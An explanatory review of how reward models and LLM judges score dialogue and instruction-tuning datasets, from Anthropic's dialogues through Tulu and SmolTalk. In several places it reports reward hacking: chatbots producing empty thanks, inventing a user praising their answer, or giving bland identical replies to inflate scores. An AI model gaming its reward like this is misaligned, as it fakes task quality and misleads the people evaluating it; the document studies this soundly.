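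The 1.4B reward model also ranked this dataset's reply pairs poorly. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) measured its pair accuracy at 54% to 59% on test sets they had cleaned with GPT-4. A model this poor at ranking two similar replies can still give abusive ones very low scores, which fits the audit. The filter was probably much less reliable near the cut-off, where most replies scored.

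### Higher rewards and lower win rates

Baheti and colleagues then trained chatbots on the remaining replies, giving more weight to those with larger advantages, a method they call A-LoL. They tested its variants against direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learned from all the labelled pairs. GPT-4 and human annotators compared each chatbot's replies with the dataset's preferred replies. GPT-4 judged each pair of replies twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers kept only consistent verdicts. In the human comparison, three people judged each pair and the majority decided.

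Each cell in the table gives the percentages of wins and losses against the preferred replies, with the number of comparisons in brackets. The remaining verdicts were ties or "neither".

| Chatbot | Average reward | GPT-4, helpfulness | GPT-4, safety | People, helpfulness | People, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.6 | 41.2 – 55.0 (260) | 60.2 – 36.1 (83) | 47.8 – 42.8 (138) | 53.5 – 30.2 (43) |
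| A-LoL | 57.3 | 53.8 – 45.0 (249) | 68.4 – 17.1 (76) | 53.5 – 30.7 (127) | 46.7 – 24.4 (45) |
| A-LoL, weighted token by token | 57.6 | 54.7 – 42.9 (247) | 73.2 – 17.1 (82) | 49.3 – 38.1 (134) | 63.3 – 14.3 (49) |
| A-LoL with a penalty for drifting from the reference | 57.9 | 45.4 – 51.0 (249) | 66.2 – 21.2 (80) | 48.9 – 34.3 (137) | 53.5 – 23.3 (43) |

DPO had the highest average reward but the lowest GPT-4 win rates. Its lead in reward was about the size of the variation between training runs, too small for the average to separate these chatbots. The conflict between reward and GPT-4's choices is clearer in the comparison between DPO and the dataset's preferred replies. On the three helpfulness subsets, weighted equally as in GPT-4's sample, DPO had an average reward of 58.2 and the preferred replies 50.8, but GPT-4 chose the preferred replies more often.

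Length may be part of the explanation. DPO's replies were at least 50% longer than those of the three A-LoL variants, and some were very repetitive. In one example, the chatbot lists people and places it says it wants to do good things for until it reaches the length limit. A reward model that favours length might not penalise this repetition. GPT-4 was more likely to, because its instructions warned against repetitive and irrelevant details. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from what the researchers asked GPT-4 to judge.

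The human results are less clear. People put DPO slightly ahead of the preferred replies on helpfulness, and its safety win rate was higher than plain A-LoL's. But there were too few comparisons to rank the chatbots by win rate on either measure. Each chatbot had 127 to 138 comparisons for helpfulness and 43 to 49 for safety, where a difference of 10 percentage points is only about one standard error. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority, when there was one, 72.1% of the time.

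The reward models that filtered the data and evaluated the results both came from OpenAssistant, which had included some of Anthropic's dialogues in the 6.9B model's training data. A bias shared by the two models could shape what A-LoL learned and then raise its scores in the evaluation. Such a bias cannot explain DPO's high average, because DPO learned from the crowdworkers' labels and not from a reward model.

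### Scores from a different reward model

*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) scored replies from the same dataset with a reward model based on the open language model GPT-J and trained on Anthropic's pairs. The reward model gave the preferred reply the higher score in 68.49% of test pairs. The paper's results table mistakenly describes the dataset's replies as human-written.

| Replies | Average reward |
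|---|---|
| Dataset, preferred | −1.24 |
| Dataset, rejected | −1.48 |
| LLaMA, not tuned on this dataset | −1.89 |
| Alpaca, not tuned on this dataset | −1.18 |
| Alpaca, after imitating the preferred replies | −1.46 |
| Alpaca, after RRHF training | −1.03 |
| Alpaca, after reinforcement learning | −1.03 |

Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions using an OpenAI model's output, scored slightly above the preferred replies before it was trained on Anthropic's data. Training it to imitate those replies lowered its average score almost to that of the rejected ones. By this measure, the preferred replies were poor examples to imitate, even by the standards of 2023.

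RRHF is a training method that teaches a chatbot to give higher probability to replies with higher rewards. Yuan and colleagues had people compare 100 replies from the RRHF-trained Alpaca with the dataset's preferred replies. Alpaca won 59 comparisons, lost 11 and tied 30, which matches the direction of the difference in average reward. Annotators gave the same verdict on only 57.7% of the pairs they shared, but they contradicted each other outright on just 15.6%, and Alpaca's margin is far too large to be due to chance.

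Two other comparisons also fit the scores. The reinforcement-learning version had the same average reward as the RRHF version, and people split almost evenly between them (27 wins for RRHF, 25 losses and 48 ties). A version that went through a second round of RRHF scored −0.96. Against the first version, it won 10 comparisons, lost none and tied 90.

The size of the score differences was less informative. If these are ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, a gap of 0.21 between the RRHF chatbot and the preferred replies suggests that people would choose the chatbot about 55% of the time. In fact, they chose it 74% of the time, if each tie counts as half a win.

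The scores also failed badly in one experiment. When the chatbot kept generating new replies during training and learning from their scores, its average score rose to 0.34, far above any other in the study. Yuan and colleagues read the replies and found them friendly but meaningless, mostly thanks and offers of further help. Some of their chatbots also learned to add an invented exchange in which the user praises the answer, so the researchers cut off test replies after the first turn before scoring them.

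As a precaution, the researchers shortened only the test replies, which spoils an otherwise useful comparison between training and held-out data. Across preferred and rejected replies together, the training replies averaged −1.50 and the test replies −1.36, and the shortening could account for this gap. Leakage is a less likely cause, because its effects on preferred and rejected replies would roughly cancel.

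Liu and colleagues later tested averages from a GPT-J reward model more directly. They divided each test subset into five parts, had people rate replies from a trained Alpaca model, and compared the ratings with the average reward in each part. The GPT-J averages matched the human ratings poorly, while averages from Starling-34B, a newer and larger reward model, matched them reasonably well. Five averages per subset are not many, but the result suggests that the choice of reward model matters a great deal, even when the prompts and replies stay the same.

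### Later audits of the labels

Researchers still use the dataset, although LLaMA-7B and Alpaca are now of historical interest. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark for alignment research. Several newer studies have examined how reliable its labels are.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the better reply in each pair four times, without regard to the original label. They counted a choice as clear if GPT-4 made it at least three times, and set aside pairs that were duplicated, empty or toxic (where even the preferred reply was harmful). Among clear choices in the helpfulness test sets, GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworkers on 76% of base pairs, 68% of rejection-sampling pairs and 55% of online pairs. Liu and colleagues classed less than 1% of pairs in the helpfulness sets as toxic, compared with 39% in the harmlessness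 test set, which is close to the 43.7% that Chehbouni and colleagues found by hand.

Agreement fell as the gap in average reward between preferred and rejected replies narrowed, from 6.0 points in the helpfulness base subset to 5.2 with rejection sampling and 2.2 online. The pair accuracy of Anthropic's own reward model also fell over the three stages, from 74% to 70% to 67%. As with Meta's chatbots, the two replies in a pair probably became harder to tell apart as the assistants improved.

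In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) reread a sample of pairs to find out why some labels were unreliable. Some labels were plain mistakes. In one pair, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other suggestions, and the preferred reply offered more board games while the rejected one suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. In other pairs, both replies were bad, and the crowdworkers had no way to record that. Yeh and colleagues attributed most of the problems in these pairs to harmful suggestions (39%) and to misinformation or irrelevant advice (36%).

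*RLTHF* (2025) describes a reward model whose scores contradicted 25% of the original labels, even though it was trained on all of them. Reversing the contradicted labels appeared to improve chatbots trained on the data, though a contradicting score does not prove that a label is wrong.

Wrong labels shrink the gap between the average scores of preferred and rejected replies. If a share q of the labels is reversed at random, the observed gap is 1 − 2q times the true one, so if a quarter of the labels were wrong, the gap would be halved. The real effect is probably smaller, since mistakes are more common when two replies are close in quality. The average over all replies does not change, because reversing a label only moves scores between the two groups.

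## Human replies from Wikipedia-based and Reddit conversations

In Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset released in 2018, people wrote both sides of every conversation. One person, the seeker, asks about a topic, and the other, the wizard, answers using a short passage from Wikipedia. In 2022, researchers audited the wizards' replies and had workers rewrite the faulty ones in part of the dataset. This provides a rare test of average scores because the original and revised sets of human replies respond to largely the same questions but have a known difference in quality.

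In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022), two linguists audited 200 training replies. Only 24.1% were faithful, meaning that the Wikipedia passage supported everything in them. Another 62.0% contained unsupported content, and the rest were generic or uncooperative. Crowdworkers judged a sample of 4,000 replies and found unsupported content in 74.4%.

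The researchers call all such content hallucination, even when it is true. A wizard who mentions loving surfing is hallucinating by this definition, and wizards revealed opinions, feelings or experiences in about half of the hallucinated replies. The audit therefore measures how well the wizards kept to their source, which is only one part of a good conversation.

*FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) describes the corrected version of Wizard of Wikipedia. Workers edited 84.7% of the wizards' replies in 5,649 conversations. They removed unsupported claims, paraphrased the passage instead of copying it, and had the wizard admit ignorance when the passage did not answer the question. They also made the wizard a bot, so the wizard that was a surfing enthusiast now explains that it cannot surf. New judges rated 94.4% of 500 sampled edited replies as faithful. FaithDial kept Wizard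 of Wikipedia's split between training and test conversations, so none of its test conversations come from the original training set.

### Four scores added together

Baheti and colleagues used both datasets to test the training method they had applied to Anthropic's dialogues. They started from DialoGPT, a chatbot model with 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it on 69,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, on 18,300 from FaithDial, or on both combined, and tested each version on FaithDial's test prompts.

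Their reward was a sum of four scores, each between 0 and 1, and no part of it was a reward model trained on people's preferences between chatbot replies:

- **Faithfulness** is the probability, according to a classifier called FaithCritic, that the passage supports the reply. The FaithDial team trained it on 14,000 hallucinated replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and 20,000 faithful ones, including its own edited replies.
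- **Fluency** is the probability that the reply is acceptable English. The classifier learned this from CoLA, a collection of example sentences from linguistics publications. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) reports that the majority view of five linguistics students matched CoLA's labels on 87% of 200 sentences.
- **Engagement** is the estimated chance of a follow-up, from a classifier that Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, trained on pairs of Reddit replies to the same comment.
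- **Diversity** comes from a formula. It averages a weight for each word that is higher for words rare in the training set, leaves out common function words, and reduces the score of short replies.

Adding the scores gives a point of fluency the same weight as a point of faithfulness, and nobody had checked that trade-off with human raters.

### What the filter rejected

The advantage filter, which drops replies that score below the reference model's expected reward, rejected 39% of Wizard of Wikipedia's training replies and 10% of FaithDial's. FaithDial should have the lower rate, because its annotators edited Wizard of Wikipedia replies to remove unsupported claims.

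The size of the difference is less convincing, because FaithCritic was trained on many of the same replies. It was trained to give low scores to thousands of Wizard of Wikipedia's replies and high scores to FaithDial's edits, which explains some of the difference. Human ratings are better evidence that the datasets differ. Dziri and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model, on each dataset and had three people rate each of 200 replies from each version. The raters found hallucinations in 55.8% of replies from the version trained on Wizard of Wikipedia and 23.2% from the version trained on FaithDial. Among the faithful replies, average cooperativeness was 2.97 and 3.63, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 4.

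The 39% rejection rate is also far below the linguists' figure of 62.0% for hallucinated replies in Wizard of Wikipedia. The reference model was trained on that dataset, so the expected score that human replies had to beat was low. In the earlier audit, GPT-2 trained on the same data hallucinated in 81.2% of its replies, more often than the human wizards. Many unfaithful human replies could therefore still beat the expected score. Even if every rejected reply was unfaithful, about 38% of the replies the filter kept would be unfaithful too.

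The share of replies that the filter drops depends heavily on the reference model. The filter dropped 55% of the merged dataset, but would have dropped only 33% (39% of 69,000 plus 10% of 18,300) if it had rejected the same replies as before. The reference model trained on both datasets had a higher average reward on the test prompts than the one trained on Wizard of Wikipedia alone (2.80 versus 2.52), so more of the old replies fell short of it.

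The published figures combine rejections from FaithDial and Wizard of Wikipedia, but they imply that the filter rejected between 43% of Wizard of Wikipedia's replies, if it rejected every FaithDial reply, and 70%, if it rejected none. Even 43% is a larger share than before, although the text of the replies was the same and their scores had barely changed, since only the small diversity score depends on the training set.

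Rejection rates can be compared between datasets, or between training and held-out replies, only if the same reference model sets the threshold for both. Otherwise, someone who compared 39% with 55% could conclude that adding 18,300 carefully corrected replies had made the data worse.

### Why the human test replies scored below the models

Baheti and colleagues also scored the human replies in FaithDial's test set. These averaged 2.76, lower than the average for any model trained on FaithDial. The table compares them with some of the models. "Imitation" means ordinary training on the human replies, and A-LoL is the version weighted token by token.

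| Replies to FaithDial's test prompts | Total | Faithfulness | Fluency | Engagement | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 2.76 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Imitation, Wizard of Wikipedia | 2.52 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Imitation, both datasets | 2.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Imitation, FaithDial | 2.89 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A-LoL, Wizard of Wikipedia | 2.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
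| A-LoL, FaithDial | 2.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.26 |

Fluency accounts for 0.12 of the 0.18 gap between the human replies and the best model, and each of the other three scores accounts for 0.02. Without the fluency score, the human replies would total 1.95 and the best model 2.01, and A-LoL trained on Wizard of Wikipedia would tie with the human replies instead of beating them by 0.12.

The fluency classifier may be unreliable on conversation. It was trained on single, complete sentences, but people chatting write fragments such as "For sure there is", which are normal in a reply. Human writers also make real mistakes, which would deserve a lower score. Having people check the grammar of the lowest-scoring replies would show which explanation accounts for more of the low scores.

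The faithfulness scores are doubtful as well. FaithCritic flagged only 4.3% of the replies from the FaithDial-trained T5, but human raters found hallucinations in 23.2% of them. Even the best model in that study hallucinated in 19.9% of its replies, compared with 5.6% of the human edits in the earlier check. The two checks followed different procedures, but the difference is large. Baheti and colleagues' models scored 0.97 to 0.99, which suggests that they were more faithful than the people who wrote the test replies. This is unlikely, especially as the models were built on the generally weaker DialoGPT.

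The human replies did better on two qualities that the sum leaves out. They copied the shortest stretches of text from the Wikipedia passage, about half as long on average as the best model's. They were also more varied as a group, with 79% of their three-word sequences distinct, against 63% for the best model. Copying a Wikipedia sentence is an easy way to score well on both faithfulness and fluency, but FaithDial's editors had instructions not to do it.

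### Upvoted and downvoted Reddit replies

For a second test, Baheti and colleagues took 88,000 Reddit replies with at least 66 net upvotes and 87,000 with at least 6 net downvotes. They used a five-part reward that kept fluency, engagement and diversity but replaced FaithCritic with two classifiers. One estimated whether a reply was safe in context, and the other, also from Gao and colleagues, estimated its chance of receiving upvotes.

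The filter rejected 36% of the upvoted replies and 48% of the downvoted ones. In an equal mix of the two, guessing a reply's set from whether the filter rejected it would be right 56% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Each set had its own reference model, and the one trained on downvoted replies scored a little lower on the same test prompts (2.87 against 2.93), so a shared baseline might have separated the sets slightly more.

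This weak separation is partly due to how votes accumulate. A reply posted early in a popular thread collects more votes than an equally good one posted late, so vote counts measure quality only roughly. The parts of the reward also partly offset each other. The reference model trained on downvoted replies scored lower on safety and expected upvotes but slightly higher on engagement (0.49 against 0.47), plausibly because irritating comments often get answers.

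The best A-LoL models scored 3.28 when trained on upvoted data and 3.18 when trained on downvoted data. Baheti and colleagues conclude that their method can extract useful examples from poor data. The evidence is limited because they used the same five scores to select the training replies and grade the results.

### When a chatbot optimises the sum

Baheti and colleagues also trained the Reddit chatbot with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. Its total score rose from 2.93 to 3.06, compared with 2.95 after further training to imitate the upvoted replies. The table shows where the gain came from.

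| | Before PPO | After PPO | A-LoL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 2.93 | 3.06 | 3.28 |
| Fluency | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Safety | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Engagement | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Expected upvotes | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Diversity score | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Distinct three-word sequences | 61% | 3% | 71% |

The chatbot had learned to give short, bland replies to almost anything. When one user joked about display cases in a video game, it replied that it was not sure what they meant. It gave much the same answer to another user who asked whether rocket science or "bro science" was harder. Such replies are grammatical and harmless, and the gains on those two measures outweighed most of the losses on engagement and upvotes.

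The diversity score rose the most, although the replies had become nearly identical. The formula scores each reply separately, so it doesn't penalize a chatbot for giving everyone the same reply. The average can't detect this repetition unless one of the scores compares replies with each other. In a dataset of human replies, a stock phrase that appears thousands of times could raise the average in the same way.

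A similar failure occurs with newer models. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next turn in DailyDialog's human-written conversations. A second language model scored each prediction from 0 to 2 by how closely it matched the real reply in meaning and information. Training on these scores raised them to about 1.4, or 1.8 when the model could reason before replying. But the average log-probability that the model assigned to the real replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and −10.2 with it, while ordinary imitation training raised it to −1.72.

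Gandhi and colleagues then showed two people a real reply and a model's reply to each of 100 conversations, without saying which was which. The original model won 36.5% of these comparisons and the imitation-trained one 47.25%. The models trained on the judge's scores won none. Their replies were long and full of needless affirmation, whereas the Reddit chatbot's were terse, so how a model fails depends on the scorer. DailyDialog's many duplicates may inflate the imitation-trained model's result, but they cannot explain why training on the judge's scores made the original model worse.

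### Picking useful turns from BlenderBot's conversations

Choosing training data with a reward model had better results for Meta's 2023 chatbot, BlenderBot 3x. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,000 conversations between the public and an earlier version of the chatbot. Crowdworkers judged about 13,000 messages, three people to each, and rated 66.3% of the human messages good, compared with 83.1% of the chatbot's.

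The human average combines two groups of conversations with very different results. In conversations where at most 5% of messages had triggered a safety classifier, people's messages were good 75.4% of the time. In the rest, the "adversarial" conversations, which supplied 29% of the human messages, the figure was 45.5%. A held-out set with an equal number of messages from each group would average about 60%, even if neither group wrote any differently.

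Xu and colleagues trained a reward model to label single messages good or bad, using crowdworkers' judgements, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and existing safety data. Because the labels apply to single messages, the model's scores don't include an arbitrary offset for each prompt. The model was right 87.5% of the time on test messages where all three crowdworkers agreed, but this figure excludes the hardest cases.

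The researchers then added different parts of the conversations to the training data of a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot. They measured how many of its new replies the reward model labelled good, and how much their wording overlapped with replies from experts in the lab.

| Data added to the starting mix | Labelled good by the reward model (%) | Overlap with experts' replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 16.29 |
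| All human turns | 79.0 | 15.27 |
| All chatbot turns | 84.2 | 16.63 |
| Chatbot turns labelled good | 90.3 | 16.64 |
| Chatbot turns labelled good, with bad ones as negative examples | 90.4 | 17.48 |
| The same, after a second round | 94.5 | 17.76 |

Adding all the human turns made the chatbot worse on both measures, but this doesn't show that human replies make poor training data in general. The human turns came from users, many of whom were testing or provoking the chatbot, while the tests measured how well it played its own role. Xu and colleagues mention this mismatch. The table also has no row for human turns that the reward model labelled good, which would help separate the effect of bad messages from that of the different role.

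Keeping only the chatbot turns labelled good raised the reward model's own measure by 6.1 points over using all of them, but left overlap with the experts, the more independent measure, almost unchanged (16.63 and 16.64). Overlap improved clearly only when the bad turns served as examples of what to avoid.

Human judgements of the full-size chatbot are stronger evidence. Crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the original chatbot's replies good, and 94.4% after three rounds of training with the reward model's labels. The team also made other changes, such as adding rules for spotting repetition and setting a stricter threshold for accepting labels, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward model alone.

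### Scoring conversations between people

Few recent reward models target conversations in which both speakers are human. *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents one for speech. The model scores a recorded conversation 1 if both the content and the timing are acceptable, and 0 if either fails, for example because one speaker ignores an interruption. It was trained on 6,361 synthetic conversations and 389 real ones, only 100 of them between two people.

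The model was right on 98.5% of synthetic test conversations similar to its training data, but on only 86.8% of conversations between people. Its F1 score on the human conversations, which gives equal weight to the acceptable and unacceptable classes, was 0.69. GPT-4o, without special training, was right more often (92.5%) but had a lower F1 score (0.65).

If "unacceptable" was the rarer label, the two models' results together imply that between 6% and 9% of the human conversations were unacceptable. Labelling every conversation acceptable would therefore have been right at least 90% of the time, more often than the trained model was.

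The same calculation gives the average score that Chen and colleagues' model would assign to this set. The model would rate 81% to 85% of the conversations acceptable, while people rated 91% to 94% acceptable. People had accepted more than half of the conversations that the model rated unacceptable.

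## Scoring the Tulu 3 and SmolTalk training datasets

Tulu 3 and SmolTalk are open datasets that developers use to teach language models to follow instructions. Each has about a million conversations, and language models wrote many of the replies. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, scored at least 97% of the conversations in both, then used the scores to choose a smaller training set. About 95% of Tulu's conversations are single-turn, with one message and one reply, while 70% of SmolTalk's are multi-turn.

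### Two scorers on two scales

The team scored single-turn conversations with FsfairX, a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and used a different scorer for multi-turn conversations. Each single-turn score is the reward for the dataset's reply minus the reward for a reference model's answer to the same prompt. This subtraction cancels any amount that the prompt itself adds to both rewards. A positive score means that FsfairX rated the dataset's reply higher than the reference answer. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, a score of 2 means that people would prefer the dataset's reply about 88% of the time.

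The team prompted Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to rate each whole multi-turn conversation from 0 to 5, because writing a reference version of every conversation was impractical. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is a general-purpose chatbot, not a reward model trained to predict preferences.

The paper calls both the single-turn and multi-turn scores the "instruct reward", but they can't be averaged together. Suppose that in both datasets, single-turn conversations averaged 1 and multi-turn conversations averaged 4.85. The overall average would be 1.17 for Tulu and 3.70 for SmolTalk, only because a larger share of SmolTalk's conversations are multi-turn.

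### Single-turn scores by task and prompt

Single-turn scores varied by task:

| Task | Tulu | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Mostly 0 or higher, peaking at 1 to 3 | Mostly 0 or higher, peaking at 1 to 3 |
| Maths | Mostly 0 or higher, peaking at 1 to 3 | Spread evenly around 0 |
| Information seeking, reasoning, data analysis | Near 0 | Near 0, with some down to −5 |
| Advice, brainstorming, creative writing | Many low scores, down to −12 | More low scores than other tasks, down to −7 |

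Each dataset's average score depends partly on its mix of tasks. Advice, brainstorming and creative writing make up about 10% of Tulu's single-turn conversations and 4% of SmolTalk's, while maths makes up 38% of Tulu's and 52% of SmolTalk's. A fair comparison would look at one task at a time.

Llama-3.3-70B also rated the quality of each opening prompt. Replies to excellent prompts mostly scored between 1 and 5, and replies to very poor prompts between −11 and −7. Djuhera and colleagues interpret this as evidence that language models struggle to answer badly worded prompts. But the reference model answered the same prompts, so any difficulty that affected both replies equally should cancel. If the team applied the subtraction as described, the reference model's replies to very poor prompts scored much higher than the dataset's. Poor prompts may have come with shorter or less complete replies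 in the original sources, which researchers could check by comparing prompts within each source.

### Why most multi-turn conversations scored 5

In both datasets, nearly 90% of multi-turn conversations received a 5, about 8% received a 4, and the remaining 2% received 3 or less. Both averages are therefore between about 4.8 and 4.9. In Tulu, nearly all the scores below 4 went to open-ended tasks such as advice, creative writing and role play.

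Some of these high scores probably reflect good data. *SmolLM2* (2025), which introduced SmolTalk, generated the largest part of the dataset with Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model than the judge, and then filtered the conversations using scores from ArmoRM, a trained reward model. This part supplies 57% of SmolTalk's multi-turn conversations. If quality is uniformly high in both datasets, the nearly equal averages are correct, and a finer scale would also show little difference.

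The judge rated 26.5% of the opening prompts in Tulu's multi-turn conversations poor or very poor, compared with 11.5% in SmolTalk, yet the conversation scores were almost the same. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that people often clarify a vague request in later turns, but they give only one example, which can't show how often this happens.

Another explanation is saturation, where the judge gives the top score to conversations that differ in quality. Other prompted judges do this too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that preferred replies often scored above 8 out of 10, but rejected replies scored only slightly lower, and ties were common. Saturation also depends on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen models scored most solutions to research-level maths problems near 10, while two GPT-OSS models spread their scores for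 the same solutions across the scale.

Djuhera and colleagues saw a similar difference when they compared judges on prompt quality. A Qwen model rated far more prompts excellent than Llama-3.3-70B did, which is one reason they chose Llama. However, that test covered prompts, and Llama's ratings of whole conversations were still concentrated near the top of the scale.

Because the scores are saturated, the average mostly measures how many conversations have an obvious fault. If one dataset averages 4.85, a better one can score at most 0.15 points higher. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimated the noise in average judge scores on a 0–5 scale at 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark. Tulu and SmolTalk are much larger than those benchmarks, which reduces the noise from the choice of conversations. Their size does not reduce errors specific to the judge, and one judge produced all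 the multi-turn scores.

Replies to open-ended tasks may score low because they are worse, or because they are harder to score, since a request for advice has no single correct answer. FsfairX also gave open-ended tasks more low scores, but it and the judge are both Llama models and could share a bias. If the scorer underrates these replies, a dataset with more creative writing will get a lower average even if its replies are just as good.

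Researchers could test for saturation by damaging some of the top-rated conversations, for example by adding a factual error or removing part of an answer. If the damaged versions still scored 5, equal averages would be weak evidence of equal quality. People could also compare replies to the same open-ended prompts, which would help show whether the low scores on such prompts are deserved.

### Building TuluTalk from the scores

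Djuhera and colleagues first tried selecting conversations almost entirely by score. They sampled about 100,000 conversations from each dataset and kept only those with excellent prompts. From these, they kept single-turn conversations that scored above the median and multi-turn conversations that scored 5. The single-turn rule removes about half of the conversations it applies to, but the multi-turn rule probably removes only about a tenth, because so many multi-turn conversations score 5.

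This left about 80,000 conversations, but information-seeking requests had fallen to 12% of the total, from 25% in Tulu and 20% in SmolTalk. The team then added conversations from tasks whose share had fallen too far, accepting slightly lower scores or slightly worse prompts. They applied the same recipe to the full datasets to produce TuluTalk, which has 808,000 conversations.

The team trained two language models on each dataset. The table gives their average results on 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and following instructions.

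| Training data | Conversations | Llama-3.1-8B | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu sample | 100,000 | 48.07 | 33.73 |
| SmolTalk sample | 100,000 | 48.88 | 34.32 |
| Selected by quality alone | 80,000 | 48.33 | 33.93 |
| Selected by quality, then adjusted for task | 83,000 | 48.55 | 34.19 |
| All of Tulu | 939,000 | 50.32 | 35.16 |
| All of SmolTalk | 1,040,000 | 51.38 | 35.49 |
| Tulu and SmolTalk combined | 1,979,000 | 50.74 | 35.73 |
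| TuluTalk | 808,000 | 51.62 | 35.89 |

In the smaller experiment, both selected sets did better than the Tulu sample but worse than the SmolTalk sample. Adjusting for task made up some of the difference.

TuluTalk had the highest average for both models, but its lead over SmolTalk was small. With Llama, it scored higher than SmolTalk on 10 of the 14 tests and led by 0.24 points on average. The lead varied so much from test to test that the standard error of this average is about 0.43. After further training on preference pairs, the average lead was 0.12 points.

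The comparison with the combined dataset is better evidence, because TuluTalk's conversations all came from it. Llama scored 0.88 points higher with TuluTalk, about twice the standard error, even though TuluTalk is 41% of the size. For SmolLM2, the difference was 0.16. TuluTalk is therefore a more efficient training set, but the experiment doesn't show that the reward-model scores are the reason. The recipe also used prompt quality and task balance, and the team did not train on a random subset of the same size.

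### Whether the reply or the prompt is to blame

A low reward can mean that the reply is poor, that the prompt is hard to answer well, or that the reward model scores all replies to that prompt low regardless of quality. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) studied the effect of the prompt, using GPT-4o to rate prompts from UltraFeedback on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and whether the prompt can be answered. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote up to 16 replies to each of 1,500 prompts, and a reward model scored them.

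| Prompt quality | Average reward, best of 16 replies | Average reward, worst of 16 replies |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.150 | 0.092 |
| Low | 0.128 | 0.063 |

High-quality prompts had higher rewards than low-quality ones for both their best and worst replies, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the best and worst replies to the same prompt differed by about 0.06 on average, two to three times the gap between the high- and low-quality groups. The model could also answer low-quality prompts reasonably well, since its best replies to them scored higher than its worst replies to high-quality prompts. A single low score is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is low-quality.

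Lee and colleagues then rewrote weak prompts in a loop:

1. The model being trained writes two replies to a prompt, and ArmoRM scores them.
2. If either reply scores below 0.13, GPT-4o rates the prompt on the seven criteria and explains its faults.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt using that feedback.
4. The model writes two new replies, and the loop repeats until both pass or the prompt has had three rewrites.

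One of the original prompts asked, with no context, how long the needle inside a monkey's ear was. Both replies invented a length. The rewritten prompt asked about needles vets typically use for monkeys' ears, and the new replies gave a typical range and explained the needles' purpose.

The paper is inconsistent about how many prompts the loop rewrote. It describes 0.13 as the cut-off for the top 30% of rewards, which would mean rewriting at least 70% of prompts, but elsewhere it says about 30% were rewritten.

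Rewriting raised the rewards of both the best and the worst sampled replies, with larger gains for low-quality prompts. The average reward of the weaker reply in each pair rose from 0.100 to 0.114. Some of this increase would have happened without any improvement in the prompts, because the loop discards low-scoring replies and tries again. The new replies also answer different prompts, which may have different reward offsets. In a check of 60 rewritten prompts, people judged that two thirds kept the original intent, 21.7% changed it slightly and 8.3% changed it substantially.

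### What the human check measured

Lee and colleagues also compared the reward model's decisions with human judgement on 30 prompts, each with two replies. Three people judged each item, and their majority judgement matched the reward model's on 76.7% of decisions about which prompts to rewrite and on 71.4% of preference labels.

With so few items, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 59% to 88%. The second figure is even less certain, because no whole number out of 30 gives 71.4%. It would fit 20 out of 28, so the team may have left some pairs out.

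Raters had instructions to mark a prompt as needing work if either reply scored poorly. The 76.7% therefore mainly measures whether people and the reward model agreed that a reply was bad, and it can't show whether the prompt caused the problem. A more direct test would have people rate the prompts without seeing any replies, or have a stronger model answer the same prompts. If the stronger model did well, the original reply was probably at fault.

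### Rewriting prompts compared with filtering

The trained models provide evidence that does not depend on ArmoRM's scores. Lee and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train the Llama model on either the original or the rewritten versions of 32,000 prompts. They also tried selecting training examples, either by reward or with R.I.P., an existing method that selects prompts using the rewards and lengths of their replies.

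GPT models compared the trained model's replies with GPT-3.5's in the MT-Bench test and with a GPT-4 model's in the AlpacaEval test. The figures are win rates, and those for AlpacaEval are adjusted for length.

| Training data | MT-Bench (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.8 | 7.2 |
| Original | 39.7 | 11.9 |
| Original, filtered by reward | 34.1 | 9.0 |
| Original, filtered by R.I.P. | 29.7 | 8.6 |
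| Rewritten | 47.8 | 18.8 |
| Rewritten, filtered by reward | 31.6 | 10.1 |

Filtering by reward made the trained model worse, whether the prompts were original or rewritten, even though filtering raises the average reward of the data almost by definition. Some of the loss may come from having fewer examples, but the experiment has no random subset to test this.

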